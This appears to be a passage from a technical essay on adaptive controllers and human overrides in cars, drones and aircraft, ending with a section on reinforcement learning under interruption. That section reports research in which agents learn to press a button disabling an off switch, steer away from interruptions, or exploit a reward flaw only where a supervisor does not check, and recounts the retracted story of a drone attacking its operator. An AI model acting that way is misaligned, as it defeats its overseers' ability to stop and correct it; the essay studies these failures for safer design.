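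Nguyen uses a softer version. An extra term in the update law pulls the learned weights back towards the original model, and the pull grows with the tracking error. In the steering example this would be

dθ/dt = −γ[er + μ|e|(θ − 0.5)]

where μ sets the strength of the pull. With μ at 10, the driver's push in the long bend moves θ only to 0.4, and the next bend comes out 20% short. But if the car had really changed so that 0.3 was the correct value, θ would still stop at 0.4 in that bend, and the car would turn a third too sharply. Nguyen describes the same trade-off for aircraft, where a larger μ makes the controller more robust but can worsen its tracking.

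### Pseudo-control hedging

Aircraft engineers met a similar problem before they considered human overrides. If a controller commands a control surface to move 25 degrees but it stops at 20, the aircraft responds less than expected, and an adaptive controller may learn that the surface is less effective than it is. Johnson and Calise's *Limited Authority Adaptive Flight Control for Reusable Launch Vehicles* presents *pseudo-control hedging*, which lets engineers design the adaptive law as if such limits did not exist and then use it on an aircraft that has them. The method moves the reference model by the part of the motion that the controller should not learn from.

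The pseudo-control ν is the acceleration the controller wants. A fixed model f̂(x, δ) predicts the acceleration for a vehicle state x and actuator position δ. The controller chooses the command δ_c for which the model predicts ν, but the actuator may end up at a different position δ. The hedge signal is the predicted difference:

ν_h = f̂(x, δ_c) − f̂(x, δ) = ν − f̂(x, δ)

The controller subtracts it from the reference model's acceleration. If a_m is the acceleration the reference model would normally have, and v_m is its velocity, then

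dv_m/dt = a_m − ν_h

A driver's push also makes the actual input differ from the command. In the steering example, the hedge is −b̂h, where b̂ is the designer's estimate of b, and the reference model becomes

dy_m/dt = −ay_m + ar + b̂h

If b̂ is exactly 4, the reference model's output and the car's both rise to 1.4 in the long bend, so there is no error and θ stays at 0.5. If b̂ is 10% too low, the reference model's output reaches only 1.36 and θ settles at 0.48, which makes the car's output 4% too low in the next bend.

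Whether the method works while the controller is not in command at all is a stronger claim, and Johnson and Kannan, in *Adaptive Flight Control for an Autonomous Unmanned Helicopter*, make it explicitly. They write that adaptation can continue when the control signal "has been replaced by any arbitrary signal". Their argument is short. The controller sets

ν = a_m + ν_pd − ν_ad

where ν_pd is an ordinary feedback correction and ν_ad is the learned one. If f(x, δ) is the vehicle's true acceleration, the velocity error v_m − v changes at the rate

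a_m − ν_h − f(x, δ) = −ν_pd + ν_ad − [f(x, δ) − f̂(x, δ)]

The command δ_c no longer appears. The controller only has to learn the model's error at the actuators' actual position, whether it or a pilot moved them there.

The algebra is sound, but it rests on several assumptions. The software needs the real actuator positions, which Johnson and Kannan say are not normally available, so it may have to use estimates. For a system with one input, the fixed model must also have the right direction for the control's effect, and its estimate of that effect's strength must be more than half the true value. The stability proof also assumes that the reference model stays within bounds. During an override, this depends partly on the person, because the hedged reference follows their flying.

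The tests Johnson and Kannan report are narrower than the claim, because in none of them did a pilot take over while the controller went on learning. They simulated a Yamaha R-Max, a 128-pound helicopter, flying in circles while it spun about its own axis, and once the controller had learned, the helicopter stayed within 2 feet of its path. They then flew the real helicopter through a commanded move of 100 feet.

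Johnson and Calise (2007), in the patent *Adaptive Control System Having Hedge Unit and Related Apparatus and Methods*, describe an arrangement that places a pilot between the controller and the actuators. They state that the pilot can fly the aircraft without the system adapting to the pilot's control and response, and they expect this to make testing and certification easier. But the patent reports no experiment to support this, and none of its 24 claims mentions hedging a pilot's response. The claims concern matters such as actuator and sensor limits, though they cover cars as well as aircraft.

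In *Pseudo Control Hedging and its Application for Safe Flight Envelope Protection*, Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2010) applied hedging to actuator limits in a detailed simulation of a Boeing 747. They point out that hedging resembles anti-windup methods. One such method, back-calculation, limits integrator windup at handback by feeding the same kind of difference back into the controller. A vehicle that already measures the actual command for back-calculation has most of what hedging needs.

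Hedging is probably not worth the trouble for a car with brief overrides, because discarding a few seconds of data loses little information. It makes more sense for an aircraft that a pilot may fly by hand for half an hour, since a gated controller would learn nothing during that time about conditions such as ice on the wings.

### openpilot's torque learner

openpilot's torque learner combines gating with bounds, and because its code is public, anyone can check how. It estimates how much sideways acceleration the car produces for a given steering torque. The constants below come from an older copy of the code, and later versions may use others.

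Twenty times a second, the software calculates the sideways acceleration as

speed × rate of turn − g × sin(roll)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The second term removes the effect of a sloping road. The software then pairs the result with the torque it commanded slightly earlier, because the car takes time to respond. The assumed delay is the steering motor's own delay plus 0.2 seconds.

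The pair enters the data only if it passes all of these tests:

- The lane keeper has been steering for the whole of the last two seconds.
- The driver has not been steering at any point in those two seconds.
- The car is moving faster than 15 metres per second.
- The torque is more than 2% of full scale.
- The sideways acceleration is no more than 1 metre per second squared.

A one-second nudge therefore removes about three seconds of data, or 60 pairs. The code also shifts the driver-steering signal by the same delay as the torque, so with a motor delay of 0.1 seconds it checks for an override as of 0.3 seconds ago. The gate could therefore admit about six pairs from the start of each override. They hardly matter when a fit requires thousands, but the same shift would be a serious flaw in a learner that used only the last few seconds of data.

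The software sorts the pairs into eight ranges of torque, from half of full scale in one direction to half in the other. It needs at least 500 pairs in each of the four gentlest ranges, 300 in each of the next two and 100 in each of the sharpest two, and at least 4,000 in total. Even if every sample passed, this would take 200 seconds of driving. It takes longer in practice because most driving is nearly straight, so the sharper ranges fill slowly.

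This requirement gives some protection against drivers whose hands the gate misses. The software fits a straight line with both a slope and an offset. Suppose a hand resting on the wheel adds a constant h, too light for the software to count as steering. The car's acceleration is then

2(u + h) = 2u + 2h

The hand shifts the offset and leaves the slope at 2. Data from a single torque, as in the long bend above, can't separate the offset from the slope. A driver who helps lightly in every bend is a harder case. If the help is always 10% of the system's torque, the estimated slope is 2.2, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

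The fitting method allows for noise in both torque and acceleration, and the software estimates friction in the steering from the scatter around the line. It limits the slope to within 30% of the car's factory value and the friction to within 50%. It also blends in each result slowly. In a car with no saved values, the estimate in use takes about four minutes to move halfway to a new fit, and the blending slows after that. If the fit doesn't produce valid numbers, the software discards its data and starts again. In this version, only Toyota and Hyundai cars used the learned values for steering.

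The software saves the estimates and data every minute and reloads them on the next drive if the car and its settings match, so a biased estimate persists after the driver switches the car off. openpilot's steering-geometry learner also keeps most of its values between drives, but it resets tyre stiffness at the start of each one. According to a comment in *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*, the stiffness estimate can drop on wet roads and then be too low on the next drive, and the software cannot detect this.

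### When a drone pilot moves the sticks

Drone autopilots mostly learn their control gains during a deliberate test called automatic tuning. The autopilot makes the aircraft twitch, measures the response and adjusts the gains. A pilot who moves the sticks during a twitch would spoil the measurement.

ArduPilot's multicopter software pauses the tuning test when the pilot moves the sticks. It restores the original gains, lets the pilot reposition the drone, and resumes tuning about half a second after the sticks return to the centre. Restoring the gains is a useful addition to gating, because a pilot who steps in when a half-finished tune makes the drone wobble does not have to fly with the gains that caused it. PX4 is stricter and abandons the tuning attempt if the pilot moves the roll or pitch stick far enough, keeping the previous gains. The pilot has to start again, but no estimate combines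 data from before and after an override.

By contrast, ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft needs the pilot to make sharp stick movements in its tuning mode, while the autopilot adjusts its gains from the aircraft's response. This doesn't corrupt the learning, because the sticks set the bank and pitch angles that the autopilot should reach, and the autopilot still moves the control surfaces. The pilot also supplies the request in Nguyen's design.

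For the same reason, ArduPilot's hover-throttle learner needs to ignore only the manual modes. In an altitude-holding mode, the stick sets a climb rate and the autopilot still decides the motor output. Pausing all learning whenever a stick moved would be simpler but would discard useful data from these modes. The better test for a drone is whether the pilot's input changes the controller's target or bypasses the controller.

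### The data that gating discards

Drivers tend to take over when something is unusual, such as heavy rain, a strong crosswind or a badly worn road, so gating removes the most data when the car's behaviour differs most from normal. If drivers took over at random, gating would only slow learning.

Suppose a car spends 90 hours on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, and its driver steers during 5% of the dry hours and 80% of the wet ones. Gating leaves 85.5 dry hours and 2 wet hours, so the wet share of the data falls from 10% to about 2%.

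For a learner that keeps one gain for all roads, this makes little difference. If the gain is 2 on dry roads and averages 1.5 on wet ones, the overall average moves only from 1.95 to 1.99, and both numbers are too high for wet roads. The loss is larger for a learner that keeps a separate estimate for wet roads, because the two remaining hours are also the easiest ones. If the gain was 1.7 when the driver felt no need to steer and 1.45 when the driver did, the learner settles on 1.7. The car then turns 15% less than requested in the conditions that made the driver take the wheel. Collecting ten times as much data through the same gate would reduce the uncertainty of the estimate but not correct this error.

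Gating can also hide the problem from the developer. If the software measures its accuracy only on the data it kept, the estimate of 1.7 looks excellent. openpilot's limit on sideways acceleration has a similar effect, since the torque learner gets no data from hard swerves, whether by the driver or by the system. Excluding them is reasonable for a straight-line fit, because tyres respond less predictably near their limits, but it leaves the fit untested there.

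The developer should keep the discarded hours out of the torque estimate, because they contain the driver's unexplained torque, but leave them in the log with the speed, weather and steering angle at the time. A learner based on steering angle can still use them, and the developer can calculate what share of the data the gate removed in each condition. With 80% of the wet-road data missing, the developer should treat the wet-road estimate as unproven and check it on a test track.

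## When pilot and controller adapt to each other

Gating and hedging keep a person's input out of the controller's estimates, but they don't address how the person reacts to the controller. Pilots push the stick harder when the aircraft becomes sluggish and ease off when it becomes twitchy. If the software is changing the aircraft's response at the same time, the two adjustments together can make the aircraft unstable, even though either would be safe alone.

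### A pilot with a gain and a delay

The simplest useful pilot model has two numbers, a gain and a delay. Suppose the pilot is trying to hold the nose on a target, and e is the error in degrees. For each degree of error the pilot asks for a rotation of k_p degrees per second, and the aircraft delivers k_a times what the pilot asks for. The error then changes at the rate

de/dt = −k_p k_a e(t − τ)

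where e(t − τ) is the error as it was τ seconds ago, because the pilot takes that long to respond. Without the delay, the error would die away at any positive gain. With it, the pilot is still pushing left after the nose has passed the target, and the resulting swings die away only if

k_p k_a τ < π/2

For a delay of 0.3 seconds, the product of the two gains has to stay below about 5.2.

Suppose k_p is 3 and k_a is 1 when a failure makes the errors larger. If only the pilot raises k_p by half, or only the controller raises k_a by half, the product is 4.5 and the aircraft remains stable. If both happen, the product is 6.75 and each swing is larger than the last. The larger swings can prompt both the pilot and the controller to respond more strongly still. Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation* (PIO), an instability sustained by the pilot's own efforts to control the aircraft.

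Pilots do change their gain in this way. In the *crossover model*, a standard description of pilot behaviour, they adjust k_p so that the product stays roughly constant. If the aircraft becomes half as responsive, they double their gain. Tohidi and Yildiz (2022), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, built a model that adapts like this and checked it against experimental data. This works well when the aircraft changes once and then stays the same, but if k_a keeps changing, the pilot's gain lags a few moments behind.

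### What the stability limits depend on

In *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures*, Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues worked out when a pilot and an adaptive controller are stable together. In their design, the pilot's command goes into the reference model. The usual stability proof covers only the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's. If the pilot over-corrects, the model's response can swing more and more widely, and a controller that works perfectly will make the aircraft swing with it.

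The limit therefore depends on the pilot's gain, delay and speed of response, and on the reference model the designer chose, but not on the learning rate or how far the real aircraft differs from the designer's model. In Yucelen and colleagues' set-up, the pilot commands an angle instead of a rate. If the pilot's steady gain is above 1 (more than one degree of command per degree of error), some delay will make the system unstable.

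They illustrate this with a simulated Boeing 747 at 40,000 feet. With a pilot gain of 0.5 the system was stable at every delay, but with a gain of 1.05 it was not. In another set of simulations, the system was stable with a delay of 0.2 seconds and unstable with 0.5 seconds. Making the underlying controller gentler did not reliably help, because in some cases the system was stable with very forceful and very gentle settings but unstable in between.

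These results assume that the pilot's gain never changes and that the actuators never reach their limits. The claim about the designer's model is the weakest because of the second assumption. When Yucelen and colleagues doubled the unknown part of the aircraft's behaviour, tracking stayed similar but the control commands grew, and on a real aircraft larger commands reach the actuators' limits sooner.

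Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, drop the first assumption and let the pilot model adapt as well. They prove that all signals stay bounded if the pilot's delay is below some maximum, and that the maximum shrinks as the pilot model adapts faster. Keeping only one term of their condition, the maximum delay is proportional to

1/(1 + 2γ_h²)

where γ_h is the pilot model's learning rate. Raising γ_h from 0.5 to 1 halves the tolerable delay. Slower adaptation tolerates more delay but allows larger tracking errors. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a pilot who exceeds it is not certain to lose control.

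### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, NASA and the US Air Force lost an X-15 rocket plane and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Adams was flying the only X-15 with such a system.

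The X-15 needed very different gains at different altitudes because control surfaces have much less effect in thin air than in dense air. A gain that suits the edge of space is far too high lower down. The adaptive controller was supposed to adjust the gain automatically, and it had worked on earlier flights.

NASA's accounts attribute the accident to several causes. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces its start to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread to the aircraft's guidance and control equipment. It also lists the adaptive controller as a contributor. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.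 As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the adaptive controller made it oscillate in pitch until aerodynamic forces broke it apart, according to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017). Orr and colleagues conclude that the accelerations had incapacitated Adams, who died in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

Explanations of why the controller behaved as it did are later interpretations. In 2014, 47 years after the accident, Dennehy and colleagues were still trying to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems failed. Orr and colleagues simulated the controller, reached new conclusions about its behaviour, and also blamed oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the behaviour with a detailed model of the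 controller and proposed a replacement with a stability proof. Such a proof wouldn't have fixed the pilot's instruments. Simulating the controller can show that a mechanism could have caused the accident, but other mechanisms might fit the same records.

The accident is weak evidence about pilots and controllers adapting to each other. Adams had faulty instruments and possibly vertigo, and he may have been unable to fly by the time of the final oscillation. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo, both of which address disorientation.

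### Three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18

NASA later tested the interaction between pilot and controller directly, on a modified F/A-18 whose software could make the healthy aircraft fly as if it were damaged. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, compared a non-adaptive controller with three adaptive ones:

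- The *simple* version had, in effect, one adjustable parameter for pitch and one for roll.
- The *restrained* version had the same parameters, with added terms to damp swings in their values and to slow learning during large motions.
- The *extended* version added a further parameter on each axis for disturbances that vary over time.

The pilots tracked another aircraft through a 2 g turn or held formation behind it. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means the aircraft needs no improvement. One simulated failure removed 80% of the pitch damping, the tendency of a pitching motion to die away. Another reduced the roll damping by 117%, so a roll tended to grow instead.

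After either failure, all three adaptive controllers made it easier to bring the aircraft onto its target. They helped less with holding it there precisely, although the extended version brought the ratings for this task back to satisfactory after the roll failure.

The ratings did not always follow the measured tracking error. With the restrained version, one pilot's error after the pitch failure returned to the level of a healthy aircraft, but he rated it 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft without adaptation. He noticed a figure-eight motion, which the researchers traced to wrong adjustments in roll. The same pilot also gave the extended version a 5 when nothing had failed. Its extra pitch parameter was changing how the aircraft responded to the stick, which led to aggressive inputs and a mild PIO. He had to ease off and "let everything kind of die out".

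The most serious event was a severe roll oscillation with the restrained version after the roll failure. The F/A-18 had met the vortex from the leading aircraft's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. The update law multiplies the tracking error by the roll rate, so under a steady push the direction in which the parameter moved depended on the direction of roll. The parameter began at the value that cancelled the failure, but one roll drove it towards zero, which brought the failure's effect back. About two seconds later, another roll took it to the opposite value, which roughly doubled the failure's effect and set off the PIO. The vortex had made the controller adapt wrongly, much as a driver's light push does to a lane keeper in a long bend.

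The pilot then repeated the task and may have flown more gently the second time. The published rating and error come from that second attempt, so a reader who compared the controllers only by their scores would miss the oscillation.

The two versions had ranked differently in simulation, where rapid pilot commands made the simple version adapt too far, until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. The researchers added the restraints to prevent this. In flight, the simple version showed no significant side effects, while the restrained one was prone to PIO. This shows that an extra safeguard can create a new problem for the pilot, though the tests had too few pilots to prove that simpler is safer.

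In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested the same controllers on failures that link pitch and roll. When a sideways stick movement also pitched the aircraft, more complex controllers generally did better, and the extended version earned the same ratings for precise tracking as a healthy aircraft. Results were mixed when the left stabilator (a movable tail surface) was frozen. One pilot rated every controller the same for precise tracking. Another preferred the simple version to no adaptation, but the restrained version lost this advantage because its pitch parameter kept moving and he had to compensate.

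### Steering a simulated rocket by hand

NASA used the same F/A-18 to find out whether astronauts could steer its Space Launch System rocket by hand while the rocket's adaptive controller was running. NASA says this controller borrows concepts from the X-15's. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, by Hanson, Miller and colleagues, reports the tests.

The controller multiplies the ordinary autopilot's output by one adaptive gain, which is normally 1 and always stays between 0.5 and 2. Large tracking errors raise the gain. Rapid oscillations in the control signal lower it, because they usually mean that the autopilot is shaking the rocket's flexible body or sloshing its fuel. A third term pulls the gain back towards 1.

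Two pilots flew 25 runs of about 70 seconds each, with software making the F/A-18 pitch like the rocket. The stick set a pitch rate for the controller to follow. This arrangement protects the learning when fixed-wing drones tune themselves, but it didn't here. Brisk stick movements produced rapid oscillations in the control signal, and the software lowered the gain as if the rocket were vibrating. The aircraft became sluggish, so the pilot pushed harder and the gain fell further. Whether a pilot's request is harmless thus also depends on which signals the controller learns from.

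Without any failures, adaptation led to equal or worse PIO ratings and more work for the pilot in three of four comparisons. In a test with wind shear and two engine-steering failures, one pilot's inputs made the gain swing between 0.5 and 2. He described the oscillation as divergent and rated it "a good, solid five" on a PIO scale where higher is worse. When he repeated the test with gentler inputs, the gain stopped swinging and he rated it 4.

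In the simple pilot model, a fourfold range in the adaptive gain can cause trouble. Suppose k_p is 3 and the adaptive gain is 1, so their product is 3. If the adaptive gain falls to 0.5, the pilot doubles k_p to 6 to compensate. If tracking errors then push the adaptive gain up to 2, the product rises to 12, more than twice the limit of 5.2, and stays there until the pilot notices and lowers k_p.

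Adaptation also helped in some runs. In a test with sloshing fuel, one pilot's commands made the slosh unstable when the adaptive controller was off, and the simulated rocket exceeded its load limit after 48 seconds. With the controller on, he completed the run. The pilots sometimes outperformed the autopilot without adaptation, but never the autopilot with adaptation.

Hanson and colleagues recommend against combining manual steering with the adaptive controller unless NASA changes the design. They don't expect gentler flying to be enough, since a crew would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when pilots tend to push harder. The manual steering was a prototype, with a different stick and view from the rocket's, so the exact ratings may not apply to the real vehicle. But the feedback between pilot effort and adaptive gain is likely to appear in any design that uses the same signals.

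### Faster or slower adaptation

Slowing the controller down gives the pilot time to adjust, but it may also increase errors. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* reports a simulator experiment with control-surface failures in which pitch errors, roll errors and stick input all increased when the controller took longer to adapt. Subjects also made extra stick inputs while it was still adapting. The paper concludes that a controller should adapt as fast as possible.

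These findings are compatible with the flight tests if the controller is adapting to the right thing. After a real failure, slow adaptation leaves the pilot to handle a damaged aircraft for longer, and the pilot adjusts to behavior that will soon change. Fast adaptation shortens this period. In the wingtip vortex, however, the controller was adapting to an outside disturbance, and faster learning would have led it to the wrong value sooner. Faster adaptation also doesn't correct a controller that responds to the pilot's commands as if they were vibration. Designers should probably make sure the controller can distinguish a failure from the pilot's inputs and passing disturbances before they make it fast.

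### Limits, filters and a heavier stick

Limits on the controller's authority help only if they are tight. In the pilot model, a product of 3 can rise by a factor of 1.75 before it reaches 5.2. The designer would have to restrict the adaptive gain to about 0.76 to 1.32, instead of 0.5 to 2, to keep a sudden move from the lowest gain to the highest within this factor. This would prevent the runaway in the example but also remove much of the controller's ability to deal with a serious failure.

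Filters can remove the signals that make the controller adapt wrongly. For the roll oscillation, Hanson and colleagues propose a filter that strips slow, steady components from the roll learner's input. They had already used one successfully in pitch. For the rocket, they suggest filtering rapid movements out of the pilot's commands, but this delays the commands. An extra 0.1 seconds of delay lowers the limit in the pilot model from 5.2 to 3.9. *Effects of Linear Filter on Stability and Performance*, by Yousefi, Demir and colleagues, examines this kind of trade-off for a human working with an adaptive controller.

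Another approach is to change what the pilot feels. Hanson and colleagues suggest a stick that stiffens when the pilot makes rapid inputs. If the stiffness doubles, the same push moves the stick half as far, which halves the pilot's effective gain. The pilot doesn't have to diagnose the problem for this to work.

Systems Technology, Inc. developed a system that automatically changes the strength of the pilot's commands and uses a force cue to show when it is active. The change in command strength is meant to suppress oscillations, but it also alters how the aircraft responds, and without the cue a pilot might push harder to compensate. Three test pilots each flew two sorties with the system and an adaptive controller in a Learjet that could simulate failures. The idea is plausible, but the company's summary gives no ratings, so the summary is not evidence that the system works.

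### Drivers and drone operators

None of these tests involved ordinary drivers or drone operators, so the ratings don't carry over to them, but the effect of delay does. Yucelen and colleagues note that researchers also model drivers with reaction delays, for example to explain stop-and-go waves in traffic. A remote operator also has the delay of the data link. Adding half a second of link delay to a 0.3-second reaction delay lowers the limit on the product of the gains from 5.2 to about 2. A pilot who normally works at 3 would then be unstable even with an aircraft that never adapts.

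Both test pilots in the rocket tests learned within a few runs to ease off when the vehicle began to oscillate. Most drivers lack this skill and may steer harder instead, and a driver who has just taken over may need several seconds to respond properly. A typical drone transmitter has no motorised sticks, so its pilot would need a sound or a screen message instead of a force cue.

In other ways the tests were harsher than driving, because they combined severe failures with precise tracking. A lane keeper also works alongside the driver instead of between the driver and the wheels, so the two gains don't simply multiply. The pilot model fits better if a car's software changes how strongly the wheels respond to the driver's steering.

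The learning controllers in today's cars and drones mostly adapt too slowly to cause these oscillations. openpilot's torque estimate changes over minutes, while a driver adjusts within seconds, so the car is practically constant for the driver. The risk would be higher with a controller that adapts within a few seconds while a person is steering through it. A healthy car gains little from adapting that fast, and gating would prevent the problem. But a drone that has just lost a propeller may need fast adaptation to stay in the air, and its pilot is likely to be pushing the sticks hard at that moment.

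## Reinforcement learning under interruption

Adaptive controllers learn how a vehicle responds to commands. A reinforcement learner also learns which actions earn reward, so an override can change where a car later drives and which situations it avoids. Reinforcement learning researchers call an override of a learning agent (the program that chooses the actions) an *interruption*. Most of the theory on interruption concerns whether an agent that people keep interrupting will learn the same behaviour as one they leave alone.

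### Two routes

Suppose a car can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns a reward of 10 if the car completes it, but on half of the trips the driver takes over and the reward is 0. The long route always gives 6, and the driver never takes over. Without interruptions the short route would be better, but with them it averages 5, so a car that maximises the reward it receives will take the long route. The same is true whenever the driver interrupts more than 40% of the short trips.

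The car only needs to average its rewards for this to happen, and it doesn't need any representation of the driver. The same averaging can also make an agent seek interruptions. Suppose the short route carries a penalty of 10, or none when the driver takes over, and the long route carries a penalty of 6. If the driver takes over half the time, the short route's average penalty is 5, so the car will choose the route where the driver steps in.

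*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the original version of this example, with rewards one-tenth as large. A warehouse robot like Brouet's earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, but an operator stops half of its outdoor trips because of rain.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their description has three parts. The function I(h), between 0 and 1, determines whether to interrupt after a history h, for example because an operator has pressed a button. The policy π_INT is what the agent must do when interrupted, such as brake to a halt. The number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent obeys. The *interruption operator* combines these with the agent's own policy π:

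INT_θ(π)(a|h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a|h)

Here π(a|h) is the probability of action a after history h. Suppose θ is 0.9 and an operator presses the button, so I is 1. If π_INT always brakes and the agent's own policy brakes 20% of the time, the agent brakes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal in the long run. "Optimal" means optimal if nobody ever interrupted again, starting from whatever situations the interruptions have led to. In the two-route example, a safely interruptible car gives way to the driver on the short route but keeps choosing that route.

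θ has to start below 1 because the agent must explore. If an operator interrupts every time the agent reaches a certain state, the agent never finds out what its other actions would have brought. For an agent that takes a random action with probability ε, Orseau and Armstrong show that this schedule works:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Even under constant interruption, the agent then tries each of its m actions with probability of at least cc′/(mn) on the nth visit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank as fast as 1/n, their product would shrink as 1/n², which has a finite sum, and the agent might stop trying an action before it had learned its value.

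This condition is awkward for vehicles. Orseau and Armstrong point out that θ is the chance that the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. With c′ at 1, a car that had visited a state 100 times would still ignore one press in ten there, and regulators are unlikely to accept an override that fails that often. A smaller c′ makes the car more obedient but slows its exploration. However, the schedule is designed for the worst case. If the driver leaves the car alone on at least some share of its visits to every state, the car can explore on those visits, and θ can be 1 from the start.

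### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it calculates values. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move Q(s, a) a small way towards a target. If r is the reward and s′ the next state, the targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′
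- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the best available behaviour even while the agent does something else. Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including any interruptions, which makes it *on-policy*.

In the two-route example, let S be the point on the short route where the driver may take over. At S, the car can continue, for a reward of 10, or stop, for a reward of 0. An interruption replaces "continue" with "stop". With γ at 1, both algorithms correctly learn that continuing from S is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. They differ at the junction before S. Sarsa's target there is 10 on half of the trips and 0 on the other half, so it values the short route at 5 and switches to the long one. Q-learning's target is the larger of 10 and 0 on every trip, so it values the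 short route at 10 and keeps taking it, however often the driver interrupts.

Q-learning does this only if the log records the action the car carried out. If the log instead pairs the car's own command, "continue", with the reward of 0 that followed the takeover, the value of continuing from S falls to 5, and Q-learning abandons the short route too. An adaptive controller makes a similar mistake if it attributes the driver's steering to its own command.

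Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their variant, *Safe Sarsa*, fixes this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed, which brings the short route's value back to 10. The proofs assume a finite number of states, bounded rewards and an agent that can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes crashes, since a wrecked car can't return to the road.

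### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the theory holds for algorithms that use neural networks. The agent moves around a small grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 for each step. The direct path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent should ignore the button, even though pressing it would earn more reward on average.

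A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed ("up", into a wall) instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left"). They also had to turn off its usual practice of learning from the rewards of several steps at once. They discarded the worst quarter of the 20 training runs for each algorithm, so the published results look tidier than the full set would.

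A second test shows a drawback of indifference. The agent can pick up a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning calculates the value of drinking as if the agent would then follow the best behaviour available, which is still to walk straight to the gold. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

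### Agents whose actions are modified

Leike and colleagues attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is not quite right. They extend the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can describe a driver's override, an automatic safety filter or a worn steering motor. They call the extended model a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

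In this model, an agent's response to interruptions depends on the objective that its algorithm pursues:

- Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn most, take full account of modifications. They may steer towards situations with fewer modifications, or choose actions that avoid triggering one.
- Ordinary Sarsa takes account of future modifications but ignores the one that may affect its present action. It may therefore disable an off switch in advance.
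- Q-learning ignores modifications altogether. So does Safe Sarsa, which is on-policy, so the on-policy label can't be what makes the difference.

Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that an agent could do in simulation or for real. In the real task, the agent received a reward of 2 for acting honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulated task, it received 0 or 1. Before letting the agent act for real, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

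Q-learning chose the real task and tried to cheat, but the supervisor caught it every time. Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there for 1 point. The evolution strategy did not cheat in the simulation but cheated in reality, for the full 3 points. All 100 training runs gave the same policies. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure may be preferable because it shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong. The result is a warning for any developer who approves driving policies in a simulator and also lets the simulator's results influence which policies survive training.

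They also reran the off-switch test and, on a smaller grid, the whisky test. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. To get both right, a designer must decide, for each kind of modification to the agent's actions, whether the agent should learn from it. A car's designer could log a driver's override as a replaced action, which Q-learning ignores, and the effect of a weak steering motor as part of how the car responds, which Q-learning takes into account.

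### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 many news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. After training penalised this, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

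The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had described a thought experiment that the Air Force had never carried out. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

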